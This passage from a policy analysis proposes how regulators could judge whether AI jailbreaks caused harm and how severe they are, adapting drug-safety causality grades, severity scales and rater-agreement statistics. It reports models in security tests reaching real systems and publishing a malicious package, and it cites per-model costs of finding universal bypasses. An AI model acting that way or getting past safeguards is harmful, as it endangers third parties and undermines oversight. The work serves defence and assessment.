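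For bypasses, the ranking understates what outsiders can establish in one respect. A black-box tester can compare the technique with plain requests hundreds of times and establish the first link quite firmly, but cannot tell which safeguard failed. Establishing the second link depends mostly on access to other models, which a regulator can usually get. Outsiders are weakest when the model changes without notice, because a failed retest could mean either that the report was wrong or that the developer had fixed the problem. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the exact model and settings that produced it. Without such a record or access to the preserved old version, an outside assessor should not rate the first link above probable.

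The full text that a model received, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they normally stay with the developer. The developer therefore has the best evidence and also the strongest interest in a low severity grade, which is a good reason to give an independent tester the same access.

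Even full access to a model does not guarantee that a developer can explain what caused an incident. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had complete access, but could say only that a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part".

### Separating what happened from why

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined incidents in which AI agents broke rules or crossed boundaries without a person directing them to. They rated each incident on four dimensions, two of which were their confidence that an agent had performed the actions and their confidence in the explanation. They rated an explanation high only if a controlled comparison or independent corroboration supported it. Of the 16 entries in their table, 13 have a high rating for who acted, but only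 one, an academic experiment on pricing, has a high rating for why.

Their most useful example is Anthropic's account of its own security tests. The company had told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open and the models reached real systems. One model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the model's behaviour. Anthropic based this judgement partly on the models' statements that they were in a simulation, but in September it concluded that this reasoning was biased. It changed its explanation of why the models had carried out the actions, but not its view that they had done so.

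Lemieux and Abouzeid excluded cases in which people directed the misuse, so their ratings do not transfer directly to bypasses, though the distinction does. A developer may be right that a technique worked but wrong about why, and the reason determines whether a narrow patch will be enough. Assessors should treat the developer's first explanation as provisional until someone else has tested it, and should give little weight to a model's own account of its behaviour.

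### Proposed categories for a bypass

The following table adapts the WHO categories to the three links. It is a proposal, and no regulator uses it.

| Level | Technique produced the output | Output added to the baseline | Output contributed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | The technique works on the old configuration, fails after a specific fix and works again when the tester restores the old configuration; plain requests almost never work | In an independent uplift study, people succeed with the bypassed model and similar people fail with baseline tools | Records show the attacker using this output, and investigators have ruled out other sources |
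| Probable | The technique caused more than half of its successes, but the tests with and without a fix are incomplete | Suitable baseline tools fail under the same conditions, but nobody has run an uplift study | Records show the attacker using similar material, and other sources are unlikely |
| Possible | A complete log shows the output, but plain requests may explain half or more of the successes, or nobody has tried them | Baseline tools match the output only with hints or extra skill, or the comparison is incomplete | The attacker had the output but could have relied on another source |
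| Unlikely | Plain requests work about as often | Suitable baseline tools match the output under the same conditions | The attack came before the output or did not use it |
| Conditional | The tester is waiting for the old configuration | Comparison tests are still running | Investigators are still examining the affected systems |
| Unassessable | The old version is gone and no complete log exists | Nobody kept enough of the output to compare | Nobody can recover the attacker's or victim's records |

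The assessor should keep the three levels separate because they matter for different decisions. The first helps to decide whether the developer must report the bypass. A "probable" rating should be enough to require a report. If the developer has not tried plain requests, "possible" should be enough, since otherwise it could avoid the duty by not testing. The assessor uses the second level, along with the date and the list of tools, to grade severity. For the third, "possible" should normally be enough to send an incident report, since the EU code requires only reasonable suspicion that the model was involved.

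## Grading how severe it is

If the output added something to the baseline, the assessor has to decide how much it added and how easily other people could get the same help. The words Sacks and Anthropic used for Amazon's bypass, "serious" and "minor", had no agreed definition. Drug researchers have the same trouble with "mild" and "severe", so they write down what each grade means for each kind of event.

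### Written anchors in drug trials

Cancer trials commonly use the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, a catalogue from the US National Cancer Institute. Grade 1 is mild, grade 2 moderate, grade 3 severe but not immediately life-threatening, grade 4 life-threatening, and grade 5 death. Two doctors could still disagree about where "moderate" ends, so the catalogue also has an anchor, a specific description, for each grade of each event. These are the main anchors for two common events in version 5:

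| Grade | Diarrhoea | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 4 extra stools a day over baseline | 38.0 to 39.0°C |
| 2 | 4 to 6 extra stools a day | Above 39.0 and up to 40.0°C |
| 3 | 7 or more extra stools a day, or a need for hospital admission | Above 40.0°C for 24 hours or less |
| 4 | Life-threatening; the patient needs urgent treatment | Above 40.0°C for more than 24 hours |
| 5 | Death | Death |

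When each severity grade is anchored to a count or measurement, a developer and regulator who disagree about whether a bypass is "severe" can check the figure. A developer that wants a lower grade has to show that the figure is wrong.

The diarrhoea grades measure change from the patient's own baseline. Researchers normally record the baseline before the first dose, when nobody knows how the patient will respond, so neither side can pick a convenient one afterwards. Grades also keep the same general meaning across events, so a doctor can compare a grade 3 fever with grade 3 diarrhoea even though the units differ. Some events can't reach the top of the scale. In version 5, nausea stops at grade 3, however many patients have it.

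### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the start of July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Output at the level of a cyber expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4 points) |
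| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability (0 points) | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with a single prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (0 points) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full points) |

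Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. Anthropic judges capability gain by whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, or only a novice. It judges ease of weaponisation by how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A technique that only an AI specialist can use, after weeks of practice, might still produce attacks that no human expert could write. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker must already know enough about attacking computers to sort good results from bad.

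An assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the assessor scores the other axes, and the total number of points determines the level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, a critical finding would be 64 times as serious as a low one, so a regulator should not treat a handful of low findings as equivalent to a critical one.

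The assessor may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output dangerous enough to need a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a bypass that becomes materially worse when combined with other known ones.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A demonstration of SQL injection, a basic attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials. Few people would dispute either rating, so the scale will be most useful for findings in the middle, where the axes suggest different levels of severity.

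### Working through Log4Shell

The 2021 version of Anthropic's Log4Shell example is one of these harder cases. Log4Shell was a flaw in very widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose a bypassed model had found it in December 2021, and that no other tool could have. The capability gain would be at or near 4. But if the technique worked only on this flaw and a trusted reporter kept it confidential, breadth and discoverability would both be zero, and only ease of weaponisation could add to the total.

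That total is modest for a finding that could have exposed a large part of the internet. The assessor would have to use discretion to raise it, and one of the reasons Anthropic lists for doing so, a novel and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software, describes Log4Shell exactly. The final rating in this example therefore depends largely on the assessor's discretion.

Today the same result has no capability gain, so scoring stops at zero even if the technique is public and works first time.

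There was also a period in between, when the flaw was public but many servers were still unpatched. Help with finding the flaw was useless by then, but help with attacking thousands of those servers might have been very useful. The assessor should therefore name the task as well as the date. For example, "no gain in finding Log4Shell" is specific enough to test, unlike "no gain from Log4Shell".

### Other ways to divide up severity

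CNAS proposed four axes of its own on June 26, a few days before Anthropic outlined its criteria. They overlap with Anthropic's but do not match them:

| CNAS axis | From lowest to highest | Nearest Anthropic axis | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many in one domain; many across several domains | Breadth | Anthropic counts only cyber tasks |
| Depth | One exchange; a longer conversation; a long task that the model carries out as an agent | None | Anthropic has no separate score for this |
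| Unlocks | Mild or already available content; severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain | CNAS puts more weight on how dangerous the content is, Anthropic on whom it helps |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team; moderately capable groups sharing methods; a published technique; a published prompt | Discoverability, with some ease of weaponisation | CNAS treats a ready-made prompt as worse than a published method |

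Depth is the most useful addition. A model that answers one question about attacking a network leaves the attacker to do the rest, while a model working as an agent could carry out the attack itself. The single-exchange and longer-task versions of AISI's Fable 5 bypass could score similarly on Anthropic's axes, although a higher score for capability gain might capture part of the difference.

CNAS does not assign points or say how to combine the axes. It wants the government to match its response to the overall risk, with options ranging from a patch to cutting off public access. This avoids the problems of a formula, but two officials could agree about every axis and still disagree about the overall risk.

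Neither design accounts for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a technique that works on both a customer-service chatbot and a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems. The second case is clearly worse for the company. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so it could reasonably grade a bypass for the most powerful access that ordinary customers can buy, and let each customer adjust the grade for its own systems.

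In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide, CVSS-style rating system that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These are close to three of Anthropic's axes, so the industry seems to be settling on a design similar to the July draft. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, so the proposal has wider backing than one company could give it, but the Forum's members still make the models that the scale would grade.

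Resilient Cyber warns that such a scale will face the same doubts as a software company's ratings of flaws in its own products. It recommends moving the work to a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is already drafting a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation. The concern is still reasonable, especially since Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers contest severity even when an established testing organisation brings them a finding.

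Governments could also write the scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It bases this approach on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The levels would apply to whole AI models, but they would also help grade bypasses. A bypass cannot unlock an ability the model lacks, so the model's hazard level would limit how severe any bypass could be.

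### What goes wrong when scores are added

Adding points can rank an easy, public but trivial finding above a rare and dangerous one. Suppose the trivial finding scores 1 for capability gain and full points on the other three axes, while the dangerous one scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the rest. The trivial finding has the higher total if the other three axes are worth more than 3 points combined. If each were worth 2, the totals would be 7 and 4. Since a higher total never gives a lower level, the trivial finding would be graded at least as severe as the dangerous one.

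There is a respectable argument for adding. The harm to expect from a bypass is roughly a product:

harm ≈ *G* × *B* × *E* × *D*

Here *G* is the extra damage an attacker can do with one use, *B* is the number of tasks the technique works on, *E* is the share of attackers skilled enough to use it, and *D* is the share who can obtain it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(harm) ≈ log *G* + log *B* + log *E* + log *D*

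Adding points would be correct if one point on any axis multiplied harm by the same factor. The trivial finding might then deserve its high grade, because a million small thefts can cost more than one large one. The stop rule would also make sense, since zero gain multiplied by anything is still zero.

A point is unlikely to be worth the same on every axis. Moving from 1 to 4 on capability gain could be the difference between defacing a website and shutting down a power grid, while the top and bottom of the ease axis might differ only by a few hours of retries. Unless someone calibrates the points against real attacks, the total score has no clear meaning.

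CVSS handles this somewhat better. In version 3.1, impact can contribute almost six points to a flaw's score, and ease of exploitation at most 3.9. A flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit, but that leaks only a little data, scores 5.3. A flaw that gives complete control but needs local access, high privileges and a victim's cooperation scores slightly higher, at 6.5.

Anthropic's discretionary step lets an assessor raise the score of a rare, dangerous finding, but not lower a trivial one's score when it is too high. If many trivial findings received high grades, regulators would either overreact to them or start to ignore high grades.

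A bypass scores zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so responsible reporting makes the finding look less severe. The developer could then use the low grade to justify a slow repair, even though one reporter's silence is weak evidence that nobody else has found the technique.

Even a well-designed score can mislead people who rely on it alone. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS scores with a decision method that considers more context. Much of the information missing from the scores was whether anyone was exploiting the flaw. The record of a bypass should likewise state, next to its grade, whether anyone outside the original test has used it.

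### Using attack cost as an anchor

Discoverability is the easiest axis to measure, because testers can record how much money or time they needed to find a bypass. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared four leading models by how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal bypass, defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts to calculate this. AISI has measured the time its expert testers needed, and the security company Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt succeeds.

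| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost of finding a universal bypass (FAR.AI) | Grok 4.5: $24 for cyber, $58 for one that worked in every domain tested; Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300; Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: none found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
| Time to a bypass (AISI) | GPT-5.5: a universal bypass within six hours; Fable 5: one for single exchanges within hours, and for longer tasks within days |
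| Chance of success in one attempt (Gray Swan) | Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse; GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4% for chemical misuse |

AISI got past Fable 5's safeguards in single exchanges within hours, whereas FAR.AI found no universal bypass and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. These results don't necessarily conflict. FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, while AISI's testers are among the most skilled in the world. The two groups also counted different things, since Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal bypass before the launch. FAR.AI acknowledges that an expert could find many more ways in, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal bypasses about tenfold.

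Wages offer a rough way to compare the figures. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of one expert's time costs $1,200, and a 40-hour week costs $8,000. The following anchors for discoverability are a proposal, with each step about ten times as expensive as the last:

| Score | Cost of finding the technique, including labour |
|---|---|
| 4 | None, because it is already public |
| 3 | Under $100 |
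| 2 | $100 to $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 0 | More than $10,000 |

On this scale, the cheapest universal bypass of Grok 4.5 would score 3 and the one AISI found for GPT-5.5 would score 1, if a single expert did the work. A bypass that cost $24 to find would still score 3 if the reporter told only the developer, because the next person could find it just as cheaply.

The assessor would start with the reporter's record of the time and money spent on a new bypass. Reporters who want a high grade have a reason to leave out their failed attempts. In an important case, a second team that has not seen the technique could look for one with the same effect, within a fixed budget. If it finds one for less than the reporter spent, the assessor should use the lower figure.

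The cost of a bypass doesn't measure how much capability an attacker gains. Getting past Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards costs very little, but the attacker's gain depends on how good Grok 4.5 is at hacking. Cost estimates also need dates, because costs will change as attack tools improve. A narrow bypass can cost less than a universal one, and Amazon found its narrow bypass within days of Fable 5's release.

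Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* suggests a similar anchor for ease of weaponisation. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 on average to succeed once at a 5.7% success rate, and about 71 at 1.4%. Both rates are averages over many different attacks, so they describe the strength of a model's safeguards. For one reported technique, the assessor should use the success rate from the reproduction test.

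### Who sets the baseline, and on what date

Under the stop rule, the baseline is the most important point to dispute, because if the developer persuades the assessor that other tools offer the same help, the finding is CJS-0 and nobody scores the remaining axes. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the "baselining challenge" an open question that shared industry practices might help resolve. Anthropic's draft measures capability gain against what is available at the time of assessment, but does not specify who decides what counts as available.

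A developer can also manipulate the date. If it delays an assessment by three months, a rival may release a model with the same abilities in the meantime, and the gain disappears. Drug researchers avoid this problem by recording the baseline before treatment starts. Here, the regulator and independent testers could keep a public list of tools and models, with their tested abilities, and update it every quarter. The assessor would use the latest list published before the report arrived.

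A quarterly list will sometimes be out of date, and a developer could fairly object that a tool released last week already does the same thing. The developer should be able to add that tool if it was available before the report arrived and an independent tester confirms that it matches the output under the same conditions. The regulator should be able to remove a tool on the same terms, for instance if its maker has withdrawn it.

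Every developer could still use a falling baseline to excuse its own bypass. Suppose bypassing the safeguards on developer A's model gives attackers a new ability. Six months later, developer B's model has the same ability and equally weak safeguards. A can say its bypass adds nothing because B's model is available, and B can say the same about A's. Both findings would be graded CJS-0, even though attackers are much better off than they were six months earlier.

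If severity is measured against what attackers can already get from other models, the least careful developer has the most influence on the baseline. FAR.AI's results mean that, in July, anyone with $24 and similar tools could find a universal cyber bypass for Grok 4.5. If the baseline includes whatever an attacker can get that way, a bypass of any other model adds only what goes beyond Grok 4.5's abilities, so one company's weak safeguards would lower the severity of every other company's failures.

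The solution proposed here is to give each bypass two grades, based on the two comparisons the assessor made when judging causality. The first compares the bypass with everything an attacker can use today, and the second leaves out models whose own safeguards failed. A bypass might be grade 0 on the first and grade 3 on the second. The first grade should guide emergency measures. The second should determine how urgently the developer must repair its safeguards, and another company's failure would not reduce it.

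Neither grade shows how far the baseline has moved. A regulator could track the total change by testing new models against the tools available on one fixed date, as economists measure inflation by comparing prices with those of a fixed base year.

### From cyber attacks to biology

Anthropic wrote its scale for cyber offence, and several of its choices would be wrong for biology. The scale gives its highest rating for capability gain to output that helps experts. In cyber offence, help for novices often adds little because free hacking tools are plentiful. In biology, presumably very few people both have the training to make a weapon and want to use one, so a model could do the most damage by giving novices the training they lack.

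Breadth would also mislead for biology. A cyber technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but one dangerous pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. On the other hand, a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which the CJS axes measure. The baseline also behaves differently, because instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose most of their value once the company patches it, while instructions for making a pathogen may stay useful for decades.

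Cancer trials solve the same kind of problem by giving fever and diarrhoea the same five grades but separate anchors. A scale for bypasses could do this too. The following grades are a proposal, and they describe capability gain against a dated baseline:

| Grade | General meaning | Cyber anchor | Biological anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | Finds a flaw that common scanners already detect | Repeats what a standard textbook contains |
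| 1 | Saves time on something the user could already do | Speeds up routine attack steps for a professional | Gathers scattered published facts for a trained biologist |
| 2 | Replaces ordinary training for one step | Lets a novice exploit a known flaw that needs professional skill | Lets a novice complete one sensitive laboratory step |
| 3 | Replaces rare expertise for one step, or ordinary training for a whole attack | Lets a professional find flaws that only top specialists find, or lets a novice take over a company's network | Lets a trained biologist complete a sensitive step that few specialists have mastered |
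| 4 | Makes possible an attack that could kill many people or disrupt a country | Finds and exploits an unknown flaw in software that critical services widely use | Lets someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties who otherwise could not |

The scale has no equivalent of the drug catalogue's grade 5, which means death, because a bypass that contributed to a death would be part of an incident, and incidents have their own reporting rules. The scale also doesn't rate separately how much the bypass helps an attacker, because its anchors already distinguish help with one step from help with a whole attack.

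Breadth, ease and discoverability would affect the grade less than they do in Anthropic's draft. Together they could raise it by one, up to a maximum of 4, if at least two of these were true:

- The technique works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests tested in the domain.
- It succeeds in at least half of attempts by someone with no special skill at prompting.
- It is public, or cost less than $1,000 to find.

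A grade of 0 would stay at 0. An easy, public technique with a capability gain of 1 could reach grade 2 at most. A confidential technique that revealed a vulnerability as serious as Log4Shell would be grade 4, and the assessor would have no discretion to change that. The drawback of this design is that it ignores small differences. A grade 3 bypass that meets one condition gets the same grade as one that meets none, so the assessor should also report the individual results.

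The thresholds of three quarters, one half and $1,000 are starting points, and a regulator should change them if they put obviously different cases in the same grade. It could check for this by grading old bypasses whose consequences people now understand. Checking will be harder in biology than in cyber offence, because nobody can safely or ethically test whether a bypass lets someone make a weapon. Researchers can test harmless steps that need similar skills, but the assessor will have to judge how strongly success at those steps suggests that someone could make a weapon.

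## How far independent assessors agree

A severity scale can help settle a dispute only if people who apply it separately to the same evidence usually reach the same grade. Drug researchers test their own methods for this by giving several assessors the same set of cases, keeping them from conferring and counting how often their answers match. The count needs correcting because assessors who guessed would sometimes match too.

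### Correcting for chance

Suppose two assessors grade 100 bypass reports as either minor or severe. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| | Evenly mixed reports | Mostly minor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "minor" | 45 | 88 |
| Both choose "severe" | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first assessor chooses "severe" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second assessor chooses "severe" | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
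| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the mixed set, each assessor calls half the reports severe. If they graded at random in those proportions, both would choose "severe" for 25% of reports and "minor" for another 25%, so they would agree half the time. In the mostly minor set, each assessor calls only 7% of reports severe. Random grading in those proportions would produce 87% agreement (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07), nearly all of it from both assessors choosing "minor".

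The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the mixed set, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.80. For the mostly minor set, it is (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or 0.23. The low figure reflects a real problem, because the assessors agreed on only two of the 12 reports that either of them called severe. Most bypass reports will probably be minor, so a regulator who looks only at raw agreement could easily miss this disagreement over severe ones.

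Researchers often describe kappa values with verbal labels. On the scale that Gallagher and colleagues used, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "good". These labels are only conventions, and a regulator would still have to decide how much agreement it needs before it withdraws a model.

### Agreement among drug assessors

For the drug-causality methods described earlier, agreement has varied a lot from one group of assessors to another. Gallagher and colleagues tested the Liverpool flowchart with seven of its developers as assessors. Mouton and colleagues had a physician, a clinical pharmacologist and two clinical pharmacists assess cases from South African hospitals. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compared ten methods on cases from a Brazilian hospital, with an experienced pharmacist and three final-year pharmacy students as assessors.

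| Method | Researchers | Cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | Gallagher and colleagues | 40 new hospital cases | 0.60 |
| Liverpool | Gallagher and colleagues | 37 published cases | 0.43 |
| Liverpool | Varallo and colleagues | 44 hospital cases | 0.29 |
| Liverpool | Mouton and colleagues | 48 hospital cases | 0.27 |
| WHO categories | Mouton and colleagues | 48 hospital cases | 0.61 |
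| WHO categories | Varallo and colleagues | 44 hospital cases | 0.36 |
| Naranjo | Gallagher and colleagues | 40 new hospital cases | 0.44 |
| Naranjo | Varallo and colleagues | 44 hospital cases | 0.20 |

Agreement on the Liverpool tool was highest among the people who designed it. They had revised it together three times, so they probably shared an understanding of its questions that newcomers lacked. Even among them, kappa on the published cases ranged from about 0.3 for some pairs to over 0.9 for one. A company that tests a bypass scale on its own staff should likewise expect higher agreement than outsiders would reach.

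Mouton and colleagues made the fairest comparison between two methods. For each case, two of the four assessors, chosen at random, used the Liverpool tool and the other two used the WHO categories, and nobody could discuss the cases. The two assessors using the WHO categories agreed in 34 of the 48 cases, but the two using the Liverpool tool agreed in only 22. This is surprising, since the WHO criteria are deliberately loose and the Liverpool tool is a flowchart that spells out each step.

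Much of the disagreement came from two of the flowchart's questions, including the one about how likely it was that something other than the drug had caused the event. The odds that a clinician would answer "low" were about five times the odds for a pharmacist, and a single different answer can send two assessors down different branches. Familiarity may also have favoured the WHO categories. All four assessors were used to judging causality by overall impression, and none had used the Liverpool tool before a training session on ten cases.

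Even after 12 hours of training, the assessors in Brazil agreed poorly, with kappa averaging 0.27 across the ten methods and never exceeding 0.36. They were students, and their inexperience may explain part of the gap from the South African result. The WHO categories were joint best in Brazil too, which supports using them as the starting point for bypasses, though agreement is unlikely to be much more than moderate.

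Even in the South African study, two qualified assessors chose different WHO categories in nearly three cases out of ten. A one-category difference between a developer and a regulator may therefore be normal variation, and neither should treat it as a sign of bad faith. Larger gaps deserve an explanation. Only three of the study's 48 cases had WHO ratings more than one category apart or were called unassessable by just one assessor.

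### Why two AI studies got opposite results

Assessors' agreement on AI safety varies even more widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had a written description of every point on the five-point scales and first spent 90 minutes practising and comparing ratings.

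The psychiatrists' intraclass correlation for the severity of potential harm was 0.186. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers, so over 80% of the variation came from the psychiatrists' disagreement and from measurement error. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of assessors, was −0.001, which means agreement was no better than chance. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they rely on ratings.

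*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports far closer agreement among eight participants from universities and industry. They used a scoring system that extends CVSS to AI agents, and each rated 15 of 25 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments. Pairs of participants put a threat in the same severity band 92.3% of the time, and alpha was 0.80.

The two alphas are the fairest comparison, since a percentage and an intraclass correlation measure different things. The gap between them is still very large, most likely because the assessors were answering different kinds of question. Whether an attacker needs special privileges usually has a factual answer once the system's design is known, and Aviv and colleagues specified the design for each threat. How much harm a chatbot's answer could do depends on who reads it, and the psychiatrists could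 not see the reader.

The scoring procedure probably also helped. Aviv's participants filled in 21 factors, and the researchers then calculated the band. Converting the factors into a few bands can hide small differences between people's answers, so the 92% agreement does not prove that people agreed about the factors. The psychiatrists instead rated severity directly. Their scores for severity and likelihood of harm were so closely correlated (0.91) that the psychiatrists seem to have based both on one overall impression.

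Both results also depend on how the cases were spread across the severity bands. Only eight of the 48 threats in Aviv's full catalogue reached the "High" band in any version of the system. If most of the sampled threats shared a band, chance would account for much of the 92%. Aviv and colleagues chose a sample that covered the different bands, and they also reported a Gwet's AC2 of 0.984, a statistic less sensitive to lopsided results. But AC2 gave a lot of credit for near misses. With only 25 threats, the 95% interval for alpha ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be anything from mediocre to nearly perfect.

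Bunched scores may have made the psychiatrists' agreement look worse than it was. One psychiatrist's severity scores averaged 4.73 out of 5, which left little variation from which to measure agreement.

Assessors should agree fairly well on how often a bypass succeeds and how much effort it took to find, because these are factual questions. They will probably agree less on capability gain, which depends partly on assumptions about who the attackers are and what else they could use.

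### The bypass scales are untested

There appears to be no published study of whether independent assessors agree when they use any of the bypass scales, including Anthropic's early draft, the CNAS axes and the Frontier Model Forum proposal that Ferreira reported. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, describes another method, which scores a technique partly by how many models and vendors it affects. 0DIN calls the method "repeatable" but also describes it as ongoing research. The five grades proposed in the previous section are also untested.

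*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested agreement on whether a bypass worked, a simpler question than how severe it was. It compared six automated tools with human labels on two datasets. Three of them, JADES, StrongReject and HarmBench, matched the human labels well. But the tools define success differently, and the choice of tool was an important source of variation, so two testers could run the same technique on the same model and report different success rates. A tester should name the tool in advance and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

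To test a severity scale, researchers could give about 50 old reports to assessors who did not help write the scale. They should choose reports spread evenly across the grades, because a random sample would contain too few severe ones. Fifty reports would give only a rough estimate of agreement. The 48 South African cases gave a 95% interval for kappa of 0.43 to 0.80 on the WHO categories, and halving that interval would take about four times as many cases.

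### Language models as extra assessors

Language models could grade far more cases than people can. In October 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* tested a system of four AI agents on 1,562 drug-event pairs. The agents searched the literature, checked drug labels and wrote out their reasoning, and a junior human assessor turned their output into Naranjo scores. The final categories matched the experts' in 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.59, which is about as good as the best human results in the table above.

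The answers to individual questions are less reassuring. Raw agreement was 96.8% both on whether objective evidence confirmed the event and on whether the event came after the drug, but kappa was 0.92 for the first question and only 0.49 for the second. The reports rarely gave treatment dates, so both sides scored nearly every answer about timing as zero. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 94% agreement on that question. On five other questions, agreement was 100% because every answer scored zero.

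The system agreed least with the experts on whether something else could have caused the event (kappa 0.27). It scored lower than the experts in 205 pairs and higher in only 23, and the lower scores made the drug look less responsible. An AI assessor with the same tendency might be too quick to accept a developer's argument that other models offer the same help.

The headline figure is also open to doubt. The junior assessor who scored the AI's reasoning appears to have also drafted the expert scores, which could have raised the agreement. One report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. The experts rated only ten pairs "probable" and none "definite", so the study has little data on the strongest cases. The study recommends using the system to support experts rather than replace them.

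Models that agree with each other can share a mistake. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three leading models graded the severity of actions by AI agents and agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.91. But whenever an attack escalated over several steps, all three gave it level 4 instead of level 6. Their grades reflected the worst single action but not the later step that made it worse. Such attacks are among the most important for judging bypass severity, so three models should not count as three independent assessors.

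The record of a bypass contains text written to manipulate a model, and that text might also manipulate a model used to grade the bypass. The grading model may also come from the developer in the dispute or from one of its rivals. For now, models are best used to gather evidence and find gaps, such as a comparison tool that nobody has tried, after the human assessors have recorded their scores. Any grades the models give should not count.

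### Noise and principle

Assessors sometimes disagree because one has misread a log or hesitated between neighbouring grades. Clearer anchors reduce this noise, and so does averaging the grades of more assessors, because random errors partly cancel out. Neither helps much when assessors disagree about what the grade should measure.

The psychiatrists disagreed mostly about principle. For example, they rated how clearly a chatbot stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4 out of 5, and a colleague gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. An average of 3 would represent neither view, and adding more psychiatrists would only move the average towards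 whichever view was more common.

The June dispute over Fable 5 was largely a difference of principle, because the two sides had different baselines in mind. A compromise grade of "moderate" would have addressed neither side's concern. When assessors differ on principle, they should report a grade under each standard. The regulator should then decide which standard applies to future cases and write it into the scale.

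Assessors could check whether they disagree because of noise or principle by regrading a few old cases after several weeks, without seeing their first answers. If an assessor's own grades change a lot, the problem is noise. If two assessors are each consistent but always differ in the same direction, they are applying different standards, though this could still be due to a misunderstanding. The clinicians and pharmacists in South Africa, for example, may have read the flowchart's question differently. Assessors should therefore explain their reasons to each other before anyone concludes that they disagree on principle.

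### Rules for scoring a disputed bypass

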